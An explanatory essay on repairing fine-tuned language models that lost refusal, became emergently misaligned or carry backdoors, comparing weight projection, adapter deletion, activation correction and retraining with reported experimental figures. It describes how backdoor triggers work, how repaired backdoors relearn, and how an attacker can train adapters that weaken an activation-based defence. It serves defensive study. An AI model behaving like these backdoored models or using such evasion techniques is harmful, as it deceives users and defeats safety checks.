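# Whether safety repairs must touch the same parameters where the problem was learned

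## What does it mean for a problem to be located in some of a model's weights?

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to a prompt. Companies and hobbyists routinely train a finished model further on their own data, which can introduce a safety problem. The model may stop refusing harmful requests, give harmful answers on subjects the new data didn't cover, or misbehave only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Anyone who wants to keep using the model then needs to repair it.

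A safety repair may have to change the same weights that the harmful training changed, or a change elsewhere may work just as well. This is hard to settle partly because "the same weights" has several meanings, and whether a repair is in the right place can depend on which one is used.

### Where the weights sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A weight matrix is a table of weights that turns one vector into another. The matrices are grouped into layers, usually dozens of them, and the model processes the text one layer after another.

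Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one position in the text to another, so that the vector for a pronoun, for example, can pick up information about the noun it stands for. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes attention as mainly routing information and MLP blocks as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

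All these parts communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Every head and MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so after any layer the stream equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and that some heads and neurons do seem to remove things by adding their negative. If a late layer can cancel what an early one added, the architecture itself doesn't rule out fixing in layer 20 what went wrong in layer 5.

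### Fine-tunes, adapters and task vectors

A fine-tune is further training of a finished model on new data, or the model that results. The weight update is ΔW = W′ − W, where W is a weight matrix before the fine-tune and W′ is the same matrix afterwards. A full fine-tune can change every entry of every matrix.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, which is now very common. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves W frozen and trains an add-on:

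W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so the add-on has no effect before training.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a matrix with a width of 4096 and a rank of 8 for its update. A square matrix of that width has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights. B and A together have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4.

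A LoRA adapter consists of the B and A matrices for all the adapted parts of a model, stored in a small file that people can share, attach and detach. They can also merge the adapter into its base model by computing W + BA once and storing the sum. Anyone who still has B and A can undo the merge by subtracting BA.

One can also treat an entire fine-tune as one object. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) define the task vector τ as all of a model's weights after fine-tuning minus the same weights before it. Adding λτ to a model, where λ is a number the repairer chooses, moves the model towards the task if λ is positive and away from it if λ is negative. Subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model restores the original exactly, and subtracting it from the original moves the weights further in the same direction. When Ilharco and colleagues applied this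 second kind of subtraction to GPT-2 Large, using a vector learned from toxic comments, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little loss of fluency.

Model merging combines several models with the same architecture into one without further training, for instance by averaging their weights or adding up their task vectors. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls a shared starting model the most important condition for success, because models fine-tuned from the same base have similar weights, and their hidden units keep corresponding roles.

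### Three kinds of problem

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, divide the damage that fine-tuning can do by whether it needs a trigger. Lost refusal doesn't need one. For example, a model that declined to explain how to build a pipe bomb before fine-tuning explains it afterwards. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. It ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 across the undamaged models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026). Some researchers instead report its complement, the attack success rate.

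Emergent misalignment also needs no trigger, but it is broader, because a model that has learned from narrow harmful data starts to behave badly in general. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models that trained on bad medical advice and then gave harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and politics. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured emergent misalignment by having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it is safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. An answer counts as emergently misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish.

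A backdoor shows only when a trigger is present. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example simple enough to follow in full. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In part of the training data the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and there the model learns to agree with the user. Asked for the capital of Peru by someone who guesses Quito, the finished model answers Lima. With the phrase in front, it agrees on Quito. Here the attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that get the bad answer, and in a working backdoor it is close to 1.00. Khilar also tracks clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions the model gets right, about 0.88 in these models. A repair has to leave that figure alone. (The same caution applies to refusal: a model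 that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate.)

### Four senses of "the same parameters"

Suppose the fine-tune has done its damage and someone proposes a repair "in the same parameters". That could mean any of these:

- The same adapter file. The problem arrived in a LoRA adapter, and the repair edits or deletes that adapter and leaves the base alone.
- The same layers or modules. A module is a single weight matrix in its place in the model, such as the matrix that computes queries for the attention heads of layer 12. The repair changes the modules that the fine-tune changed, though perhaps in quite different ways.
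- The same subspace of a matrix. The repair changes the module only along those directions in which the fine-tune changed it.
- The same single direction. The repair acts along one particular line within that subspace.

The last two need a little geometry. A subspace is a set of directions closed under adding and scaling, as a flat sheet through the centre of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of the room. LoRA updates have a small subspace built in. Whatever the input, the output of BA is a combination of the columns of B, so a rank-8 adapter on a matrix of width 4096 can push the output in at most 8 independent directions out of 4096. (On the input side A imposes a similar limit: the adapter responds to at most 8 independent directions of the incoming vector.)

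Projection removes a direction from a vector. If u is a vector of length one, multiplying any vector by I − uuᵀ deletes the part along u and keeps the rest. With u = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Replacing B by (I − uuᵀ)B therefore stops the adapter from adding anything along u. Projecting out all the directions of B leaves zero, which is the same as deleting the adapter.

A repair can change the same file and modules where a problem was learned and still miss the directions that matter within them. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied a backdoored adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 168 adapted modules. They ran harmless instructions through the model with and without trigger phrases, recorded how the adapter's output differed in each module, and projected the strongest direction of that difference out of the module's B matrix. Attack success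 fell from 60.4 per cent to 0.0. They then repeated the projection using one shared direction for all modules of the same output size. This changed the same file and modules and again removed one direction from each, but attack success fell only to 24.2 per cent. The shared direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions that mattered in the individual modules, and at least 98.1 per cent of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output, measured as squared size, survived the projection. Oddly, removing so little still more than halved attack success.

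Khilar's backdoors show a different mismatch, between where a trace of the problem is found and what produces it. Scanning the weight updates of early layers for traces of the trigger recovered one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Yet resetting all the scanned matrices to their original values left attack success at 0.97, because other layers could carry the backdoor without them. No block of four layers was necessary to it. A much smaller edit, projecting out the single direction that belongs to the recovered token in the first six layers, reduced average attack success over 17 models from 1.00 to 0.14. The projection probably works because it stops the early layers from responding to the token at all, including any response already present in the original weights. These are tiny models on one artificial task, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

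*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for behaviour in general. A behaviour can be "located" where training wrote it or where it takes effect, and the two places can be many layers apart. Researchers often locate a behaviour by activation patching, which means copying internal states from one run or model into another and seeing which copies bring the behaviour along. But a component that passes this test may only be collecting and amplifying signals from earlier components. Sun and colleagues therefore copied the weights themselves, one component at a time, from a model trained to follow instructions into its counterpart without that training. The candidates for where the skill was written were mostly in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal and later components turned it into text.

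A successful intervention also doesn't prove that there is only one location. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, deleting one direction from the activations (the model's internal vectors, as opposed to its weights) at every layer reduced refusal from above 0.9 to between 0.02 and 0.06, while deleting a random direction had no effect. Barez and colleagues still warn against treating such a direction as a model's entire representation of refusal, since other structures with the same influence may exist undiscovered.

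### What the repairer has in hand

How much any of this matters depends on what the repairer has. The easiest case is when they have the adapter as a separate file along with a clean base model, as in Fu and Gao's experiments. They then know the exact weight update, the modules it changes and its subspace, and can recover the base model by deleting the file. But deletion removes the useful skill people installed the adapter for, along with the backdoor.

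An auditor who has the original and fine-tuned weights but no separate adapter, as in Khilar's work, can compute ΔW by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. ΔW contains everything the fine-tune changed and does not separate the wanted changes from the unwanted ones. It is also hard to interpret. When Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly ΔW acts on them, the rankings for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at 0.78, so most of what the ranking picked up was not specific to what either model had learned.

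The worst position is to have only the altered weights. Li and colleagues say it is common to share merged weights openly, and a merged file doesn't show how to separate the base from the update. Given only the number 7, nobody can tell whether it began as 5 with 2 added or as 4 with 3 added, and the same is true of every entry in W + BA. A repairer may be able to guess which layers the fine-tune changed, or may find the public model it started from and so move to the better position. Otherwise, they have to repair the model without knowing where the damage is.

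### Restoring weights and recovering behaviour

A repair can aim for weight restoration or behavioural recovery. Weight restoration returns the weights to the values they had before the problem was learned. Behavioural recovery makes the model behave as it did before, whatever its weights now are. Restoring all the weights guarantees the behaviour, because the same weights used in the same computation give the same responses. But a model can recover its behaviour without returning to its earlier weights. Song and Zheng describe the simplest reason, which is that reordering the hidden units inside a layer, and the matrices on either side to match, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. A layer with n hidden units has n! such arrangements, which is more than three million for ten units.

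Weight restoration, by definition, has to happen where the weights changed. The open question is whether behavioural recovery also needs an on-site repair, which changes the weights the fine-tune changed, or whether an off-site repair, which changes other weights or only the activations, is enough.

Some off-site repairs work. For the backdoors above, Khilar tried deleting the recovered token from the prompt before the model received it, which changed no weights. Over six trigger designs, this brought average attack success to 0.05, against 0.10 for the weight edit, without reducing clean accuracy. Other repairs work only partly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on a 70-billion-weight Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 40.7 per cent after a fine-tune on risky financial advice. Adding a vector for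 honesty to its activations lowered the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the variant. On a separate test of honesty, the same intervention overshot the original model's score of 56.3 per cent, reaching 79.4 or 74.6 per cent. Neither measure returned to its original level, and whether this counts as a recovery depends on which one the repairer cares about.

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned emergently misaligned models on good answers, often on a different topic or kind of task from the one that had caused the misalignment. In most cases, misaligned answers fell to nearly zero. Nothing in this procedure steers the weights back towards the values they had before the misalignment. That may not matter to someone who only wants to use the model, but it can matter a good deal if others can train it afterwards, because the weights may still hold enough of the update that caused the bad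 behaviour to make it quick to relearn. Fu and Gao found this in adapters whose attack success had fallen to zero.

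## When does the mathematics require a repair in the same place?

Restoring a model's behaviour doesn't always require repairing the parameters that were damaged. In the simplest case, two matrices in a row, changing the second can exactly undo many kinds of damage to the first, but not damage that has destroyed information. Real models are more complicated, so researchers have also damaged models on purpose and tried to repair them.

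### Two changes to the same matrix

Suppose an adapter has turned W into W + BA, and a repairer who can't simply delete the adapter adds a correction C. The result differs from the original by BA + C. The usual measure of that difference is the Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖: square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root. Expanding the square gives

‖BA + C‖² = ‖BA‖² + 2⟨BA, C⟩ + ‖C‖²

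where ⟨BA, C⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. This sum equals the dot product of the first column of BA with the first column of C, plus the same for the second columns, and so on. Now suppose that the column spaces of the two matrices are orthogonal. (A matrix's column space is the set of all combinations of its columns, and so of all the outputs it can produce.) Then every one of those dot products is zero, and

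‖BA + C‖² = ‖BA‖² + ‖C‖²

By Pythagoras' theorem for matrices, any such nonzero C moves the weights further from the original. For example, if BA is all zeros except for a 3 in its top left corner, and C is all zeros except for a 4 just below its top left corner, the distance from the original rises from 3 to 5.

Exact restoration requires the correction C = −BA, which has the same column space as the damage BA. Most corrections overlap with the damage to some extent. If the repair is confined to a subspace with projection Q, the best available correction is −QBA, which leaves (I − Q)BA in place. When the damage lies along one direction and the repair along another at 60 degrees to it, 75 per cent of the squared distance to the original weights remains. An 8-dimensional subspace chosen at random from 4096 dimensions would remove only 8/4096 of that squared distance on average, or about 0.2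 per cent. The fit of the subspace therefore matters a great deal for methods such as Safe LoRA, which derives its subspace in advance from the weights of other models.

The same argument applies to the outputs of the matrix. For any input x, BAx and Cx are perpendicular, so C also moves the output further from its original value. But later layers may use only part of that output. Suppose the damage adds (3, 0) and the correction adds (0, −3). The total error, (3, −3), is larger than (3, 0). But if the next layer uses only the sum of the two coordinates, the error in that sum is 3 − 3 = 0, so the model behaves as it did before the damage, even though the correction moved the weights further from their original values.

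### Damage in one matrix, repair in the next

In a network of two linear layers, the first computes y = W₁x and the second computes W₂y. Damage replaces W₁ with (I + uvᵀ)W₁, where u and v are vectors. The first layer then outputs y + u(vᵀy), which is the original output plus u scaled by the dot product of v and y.

To undo this without touching the first layer, the repairer needs a new second matrix that gives W₂ when multiplied by I + uvᵀ. A natural guess is W₂ − cW₂uvᵀ for some number c. Multiplying out,

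(W₂ − cW₂uvᵀ)(I + uvᵀ) = W₂ + [1 − c(1 + vᵀu)]W₂uvᵀ

The bracket is zero when c = 1/(1 + vᵀu), so the repaired matrix is

W₂ − W₂uvᵀ/(1 + vᵀu)

When u and v are both (1, 0), vᵀu is 1. The damage doubles the first coordinate of y, turning (3, 4) into (6, 4), and the formula halves the first column of W₂. The two changes cancel for every input, so the two matrices together compute exactly what they did before the damage, even though both have changed.

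With u = (−1, 0) and the same v, 1 + vᵀu is zero and the formula fails. This damage sets the first coordinate to zero, so (3, 4) and (7, 4) both become (0, 4), and no second matrix can map them to different outputs. (If W₂ never used that coordinate, there is nothing to repair.) Even with u = (−0.99, 0), only one per cent of the coordinate remains. The second matrix then has to multiply it by 100, which also multiplies any error in it by 100.

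An adapter can also lose information in a way this formula doesn't cover, by making a layer respond to something it used to ignore. Suppose the first layer receives two numbers and passes on only the first, and the damage makes it pass on their sum. The inputs (3, 0) and (1, 2) originally gave 3 and 1. Now both give 3, so the next layer can't separate them.

### What a transformer changes

The two matrices of an MLP block have a nonlinear function between them, so the formula no longer holds in general. One such function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Doubling a coordinate before ReLU still doubles it afterwards, so halving the column still works. But u = (−2, 0) and v = (1, 0) flip the sign of the first coordinate, turning 3 and 7 into −3 and −7. The next matrix could flip them back in a purely linear network, but ReLU turns both into 0, so the next matrix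 cannot recover the original values.

With a smoother function such as SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), changing the second matrix cannot exactly undo even a doubling of the function's input. SiLU(1) is 0.73, but half of SiLU(2) is 0.88. A repairer can at best look for a second matrix that works well enough on the inputs the model receives.

The residual stream makes lost information less of a problem. If damage destroys a layer's output, a later layer could in principle recompute it from the input, which stays in the stream unless something removes it. A later layer can also cancel whatever the damaged layer added. An earlier layer can make the repair too, since the term u(vᵀy) vanishes if the damaged layer's input has no component along v. Khilar's deletion of the trigger token works roughly this way.

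However, every later layer receives the damaged output, whereas in the algebra only W₂ used it. If layer 5 is damaged and the repair is in layer 20, layers 6 to 19 have already computed with the wrong values, so layer 20 would also have to cancel the errors in their outputs.

### Faults that researchers inject

In the cleanest tests, researchers damage the model themselves, so they know where the damage is and how large it is. These tests concern lost capabilities, mostly in small models. They provide limited evidence about safety because a model that has stopped refusing has usually learned something, and adding random noise to a matrix doesn't reproduce that well. Researchers have separately tested repairing safety problems by changing parameters other than those where the problem was learned.

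Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, worked with five models of 70 million to 500 million weights. The task was to complete short prompts with the right adjective, such as "hot" or "cold". They added a rank-one disturbance to 64 columns of an MLP output matrix in each of two layers. Either a fixed script or an outside language model then chose a repair, without access to the original weights. Every repair had the form

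W_r = W_d − αUUᵀW_dM

where W_d is the damaged matrix, UUᵀ projects onto the directions suspected of carrying the fault, M picks out the suspected columns and α sets the strength.

Removing everything along the direction of the damage doesn't restore the weights exactly, even when the direction is right. In Bolla and colleagues' example, a column starts as (1, 2) and damage adds (3, 0), giving (4, 2). Removing everything along the horizontal axis leaves (0, 2), because it removes the original 1 as well as the added 3.

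The behaviour mostly came back anyway. With a fixed projection, accuracy on SmolLM2 rose from 2.1 to 74.5 per cent (75.0 before the damage), and on Pythia from 0 to 66.1 per cent (70.3 before). The weights' distance from the original fell to about 7 per cent of its former value. Choosing the right layers wasn't enough, however. A second method for estimating the directions picked the correct two layers in Pythia, but accuracy was still zero.

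Bolla and colleagues also left the damage in place and trained LoRA adapters on top of it. After 25 training steps, SmolLM2 reached 87.0 per cent and Qwen2.5 reached 89.6, both well above their undamaged scores, because the adapters had learned from examples of the task itself. The weights' distance from the original was now 101 per cent of the size of the injected damage for SmolLM2 and 118 per cent for Qwen2.5, so the adapters had moved the weights slightly further away, as the Pythagoras argument allows.

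This kind of recovery raised SmolLM2's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on 32 unrelated technical sentences from 66 to 184, while projection left it at 66. On Pythia, LoRA over the damage was still at zero after 50 steps and reached only 19.8 per cent after 100, compared with 84.4 per cent when projection came first.

A second experiment put faults in several places at once. It disturbed one attention head, scaled up two MLP output matrices and disturbed some MLP columns. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 71.9 to 24.9 per cent. Projecting only the MLP columns left it at 25.3 per cent. It is tempting to read this as proof that MLP repairs can't make up for a fault in attention, but this repair also left the scaling fault in the MLP blocks alone. The separate combinations are more informative:

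| Faults repaired | Average accuracy (%) | Distance from original weights (damaged = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 1.000 |
| Attention head | 32.1 | 0.935 |
| MLP scaling | 46.2 | 0.496 |
| Both MLP faults | 49.4 | 0.357 |
| Attention head and MLP scaling | 64.4 | 0.347 |
| All three | 71.2 | 0.051 |

Repairing everything in the MLP blocks recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and recovering the rest required the attention repair. But projection and rescaling can only correct a fault in the matrix they edit, whereas the next-layer formula is designed to compensate for a fault elsewhere. Training can also compensate, at least in part. A LoRA adapter confined to the MLP blocks reached 63.4 per cent with all three faults still in place, though some of that gain may again come from learning the task rather than from recovery. Repairing the weights more fully did not always improve behaviour.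 On Qwen2.5, repairing the attention head and the scaling gave 81.8 per cent accuracy, and adding the third repair cut the remaining distance from 0.235 to 0.047 but lowered accuracy slightly, to 80.7 per cent.

Removing the faults before training gave the best results. Repair followed by LoRA reached 85.9 per cent after 25 steps and 94.5 per cent after 500, while LoRA on the unrepaired models reached 63.2 and 82.9 per cent. The repaired models did better even though their adapters covered only the MLP blocks, while the unrepaired models' adapters also covered attention. At 25 steps, the gap was about the same when both used MLP-only adapters (85.9 against 63.4 per cent).

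In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) damaged a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, by overwriting eight rows of one MLP output matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with noise 200 times as strong as the usual spread of its weights. The damaged copy solved none of 200 maths problems, while the original solved 58.5 per cent. An intact copy then had to repair the damaged one. It could inspect and run the damaged copy, but was told only that some values were corrupt.

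It compared the largest weight in each of many output matrices with the median weight. The ratio was 1397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. It then capped extreme weights at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and 19 others, which brought accuracy to 33.0 per cent. When Fan and colleagues capped only the other 19, the model solved one problem out of 200. Capping only the damaged matrix gave 55.0 per cent, so the unnecessary edits to the other 19 had lowered accuracy.

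This repair had to be made in the right matrix, but it barely restored the original weights. The new values in the eight rows had a cosine similarity of 0.002 with the original ones, so the two were practically unrelated. The rows were also still about ten times their original size, down from more than 200 times. Apparently the model can do without what those rows used to compute, as long as they don't add too much noise to the residual stream. The failure of the other 19 edits is weak evidence about off-site repair in general, because they capped weights in layers 0 to 10 and were not designed to cancel what layer 30 was adding.

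### Damage that comes from training

Learned damage is harder to remove by projection. Bolla and colleagues also harmed four of their models by training them on another domain, at too high a learning rate, or on flipped labels. Scripted weight repairs changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in each case, while 25 steps of LoRA raised it from 34.9 to 74.6 per cent, from 60.2 to 76.8 and from 50.8 to 71.9. They didn't measure the shape of these weight changes, so it's unclear whether the projections missed the right directions or no small set of directions would have been enough.

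A repairer who also has the original weights can do better. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, computed ΔW for each matrix and split it into rank-one pieces of decreasing size. They deleted the small pieces, on the theory that these are mostly noise from training. They then tried repairing only some of the matrices.

The choice of which matrices to repair mattered for Qwen3.5-4B, which had lost much of its arithmetic ability after a fine-tune on pronoun puzzles. The original model scored 93.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Repairing all matrices brought the score to 87.7 per cent, repairing only the MLP matrices to 89.2, and repairing only the attention matrices to 58.5. The choice mattered less for Llama-3.2-3B, which a medical fine-tune had damaged only mildly. The same three repairs gave 73.8, 71.0 and 70.4 per cent.

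These results are weak evidence that severe damage needs an MLP repair and mild damage doesn't, because they cover only one fine-tune of each kind, on models from different families whose attention updates look very different. Abro and Tahir treat the Llama result as negative, since there was little to repair. The attention repair on Qwen was a much smaller edit than the MLP repair, leaving 97 per cent of the update's size in place, against 63 per cent. Like the projections in the injected-fault experiments, it only removed part of an existing update, so it tested where the damage was, not whether attention could compensate for it.

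In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) compared a targeted rollback with untargeted retraining. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on code, then maths, then question answering, then creative writing. The question-answering stage lowered its maths score from 66.5 to 59.9. The neurons that changed most during maths training barely overlapped with those that changed most during question-answering training, but the two tasks shared many of their most active neurons. So question-answering training may have harmed maths largely through parameters that maths training had hardly changed.

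Rolling back a selected 1.3 per cent of the weights to their values before the question-answering stage recovered 20.4 per cent of the lost maths accuracy. The selection favoured neurons that both tasks used and that the two kinds of training had pushed in opposite directions. Rolling back the same number of weights at random made maths slightly worse. A broader selection of 9.8 per cent recovered 57.4 per cent of the loss. But a short round of maths training after the final stage, without choosing which weights to change, raised the maths score from 57.7 to 66.0, recovering about 95 per cent of what the model had lost by then. Scores on the other three tasks moved by less than a point. These are single training runs, so small differences may be noise, but the gap between the rollback and the retraining is not small.

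## Does deleting the added weights remove what was learned in them?

When harmful training has changed only an adapter, detaching the adapter restores the base model exactly, because the training never changed the base weights W. Fu and Gao checked this on their backdoored adapters by setting every B matrix to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the adapter. Attack success, which had ranged from 60.4 to 100 per cent, fell to 0.0 in every model.

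Deleting the adapter works for someone who has it and the base model as separate files and doesn't need anything the adapter does. Often one of these conditions isn't met.

### When detaching the adapter isn't an option

If someone has merged the adapter into the base model and the adapter file is lost, the repairer has to find the original base model again. If the file survives, subtracting its update, BA, undoes the merge, but only while the merged weights still equal W + BA. People often round a model's weights to save memory, for example from 16 bits each to 4. Suppose the rounded weights can only be multiples of 0.1. A weight of 0.30 with an update of 0.06 becomes 0.36 and rounds to 0.4, so subtracting 0.06 leaves 0.34 instead of 0.30. With an update of 0.04, the merged weight of 0.34 rounds back to 0.3, which already removes the update, and subtracting 0.04 lowers the weight to 0.26.

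Rounding weights to lower precision cannot be relied on to destroy a backdoor. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Fu and Gao found that attacks using varied triggers succeeded 34.2 per cent of the time at 4-bit precision, compared with 6.7 per cent at 16-bit. They also rounded the B matrices of an adapter they had partly cleaned to 2 bits, and one pass over five poisoned examples still brought attack success back to 91.7 per cent.

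If the merged model is trained further, subtracting BA exactly may not recover the model that would have existed without it. Further training adds a change D, so the weights become W + BA + D, and subtracting BA leaves W + D. But the training that produced D took place with BA present. For example, if BA doubled one coordinate, later training might have compensated by halving the corresponding column of the next matrix. Removing BA would then leave that coordinate with half its proper influence.

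Probably the most common obstacle to deleting an adapter is that it is useful. With one of Fu and Gao's adapters, a model had learned to start its answers with a fixed heading as well as to obey a backdoor. The heading appeared in all 50 test answers with the adapter intact, and in none with B set to zero.

### Removing part of an adapter

The alternative is to remove the backdoor and keep the rest. Fu and Gao describe the backdoor as lying entirely within B's column space, and their measurements agree to eight decimal places. This is expected, because the same is true of anything a LoRA adapter learns, and it doesn't show which of B's directions carry the backdoor. Nor does it mean the adapter produces the bad behaviour alone, since the frozen base model still has to turn the adapter's signal into text.

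Projecting out the strongest trigger direction in each module also worked on a larger test, cutting attack success over 1,000 queries with unseen instructions from 70.3 per cent to 0.0. The repairer doesn't need to know the trigger. Fu and Gao got nearly the same directions when they estimated them with polite endings such as "thank you", because B stretches some directions more than others whatever the input is.

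The method's drawback is that it removes the adapter's strongest effect, whether or not that effect is harmful. A clean adapter had shortened the model's answers from an average of 141 characters to 56, and after projection the average rose back to 119.

In a backdoored adapter, the harmful and useful directions can also overlap. On average, 55 per cent of the squared length of the main trigger direction lay along the main direction for ordinary inputs (an angle of about 42 degrees). A competing method that protects the ordinary direction left attack success at 27.5 per cent. For the adapter with the fixed heading, full projection stopped the backdoor but reduced use of the heading from 100 to 86 per cent. That is much better than deletion, though the sample was only 50 answers.

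Projection failed on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where attack success across varied triggers fell only from 17.5 to 16.2 per cent. Fu and Gao had to shrink all of B to 30 per cent of its size before the exact training trigger stopped working. The backdoor was apparently spread over all eight of the adapter's directions, so it still worked after one was removed.

### What relearning shows about erasure

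An attack success rate of zero doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone from the weights. To test this, Fu and Gao merged each cleaned adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They did the same training on the clean base model for comparison, and measured attack success on 12 prompts after each pass through the examples. The loss in the last column measures how badly the model predicted the poisoned answers during the first pass.

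| Starting point | Attack success before (%) | After one pass (%) | After two passes (%) | First-pass loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction projected out of each B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.399 |
| Six directions projected out of both A and B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.981 |
| B set to zero | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 2.266 |
| Clean base model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained only on clean data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 3.020 |

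The clean base in this table never had the backdoor, yet it reaches 100 per cent after two passes. This backdoor is therefore easy to teach, and a repaired model's return to 100 per cent after two passes is no evidence that the repair left anything behind.

Projection stopped the trigger from working but left much of what produces the response in place. In the first pass of retraining, the projected adapter reached 100 per cent while the clean base stayed at zero. A larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds gave the same figures. The model with B set to zero relearned no faster than the base, as expected, because its merged weights were the same as the base weights.

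Between these extremes, the head start was smaller when less of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output remained. With 58 per cent of the size of that effect left, one pass restored the backdoor completely. With 28 per cent left, attack success reached 75 per cent, and with 12 per cent left it stayed at zero.

However, when a backdoor overlaps this much with the useful skill, erasing it thoroughly is close to deleting the adapter. With six directions projected out, the adapter can use at most two of its original eight. Its slightly lower first-pass loss suggests that it still had a small head start.

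In the last row of the table, an adapter trained on clean data resisted the backdoor better than the base did, although the base had nothing to erase. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's output directions without changing its size, the extra resistance disappeared. That resistance must have come from what the adapter had learned, which counteracted the poisoned examples. So slow relearning can mean that a repair has removed the old behaviour, or that it has added something that opposes it. A method that only removes learned behaviour can at best make the model as resistant as the clean base.

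### Correcting the activations instead

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's activations while it runs, leaving both the adapter and the base unchanged. The backdoors in the study made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The repair requires the clean base and some harmful and harmless prompts, but not the trigger.

The method first finds a refusal direction in each of the last eight layers, by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. It does this once for the base and once for the model with the adapter, and scales both directions to length one. Call them b and c. It then takes the part of c perpendicular to b, scales that to length one as well, and calls it o. As the model runs, each activation h in those layers becomes

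h + 1.1b + 0.6o

For example, if b is (1, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8), then o is (0, 1) and the method adds (1.1, 0.6). Most of the added vector points towards refusal as the clean base represents it, and the rest adjusts for how the adapter has shifted that representation.

Huo and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor in adapters for school maths and for common-sense questions. The averages before and after the correction were:

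| Model | Attack success, maths adapter (%) | Maths accuracy (%) | Attack success, common-sense adapter (%) | Common-sense accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8 → 39.0 | 72.3 → 70.3 | 73.5 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 → 40.2 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 75.4 → 60.4 | 79.7 → 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2 → 50.1 | 59.7 → 57.4 | 78.6 → 71.1 | 80.2 → 79.9 |

The useful skill survives almost intact, but so does a large part of the backdoor, especially in Mistral. These figures aren't directly comparable with the zeros from projection, because the backdoors, models and adapter ranks all differ. A repair that Huo and colleagues made in the same weights as the damage is a more useful comparison. They trained the suspect Llama-3-8B maths adapters further on clean data, and attack success ended at 78.4 per cent, slightly above where it had started. Here a repair outside the damaged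 weights worked partly, while one inside them didn't work at all, presumably because training on clean examples without triggers did little to change the trigger's effect.

An attacker who expects the correction can weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained new backdoored adapters with a penalty for moving the refusal direction away from the base model's. For one of the five backdoors, attack success after the correction was 60.6 per cent with the penalty, compared with 21.2 per cent without it.

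This kind of repair also makes no claim to erasure. Anyone who runs the adapter without the correction gets the whole backdoor back, with no retraining. (The comparison in Fu and Gao includes a method that they also call LoRA-Patch, but their version edits B, so its full return after one pass doesn't carry over to the activation method.)

### Deciding in advance where learning goes

An ordinary adapter stores everything the model learns from the training data, good and bad. A developer who controls the training can try to separate the two from the start, so that deletion later removes only the bad part.

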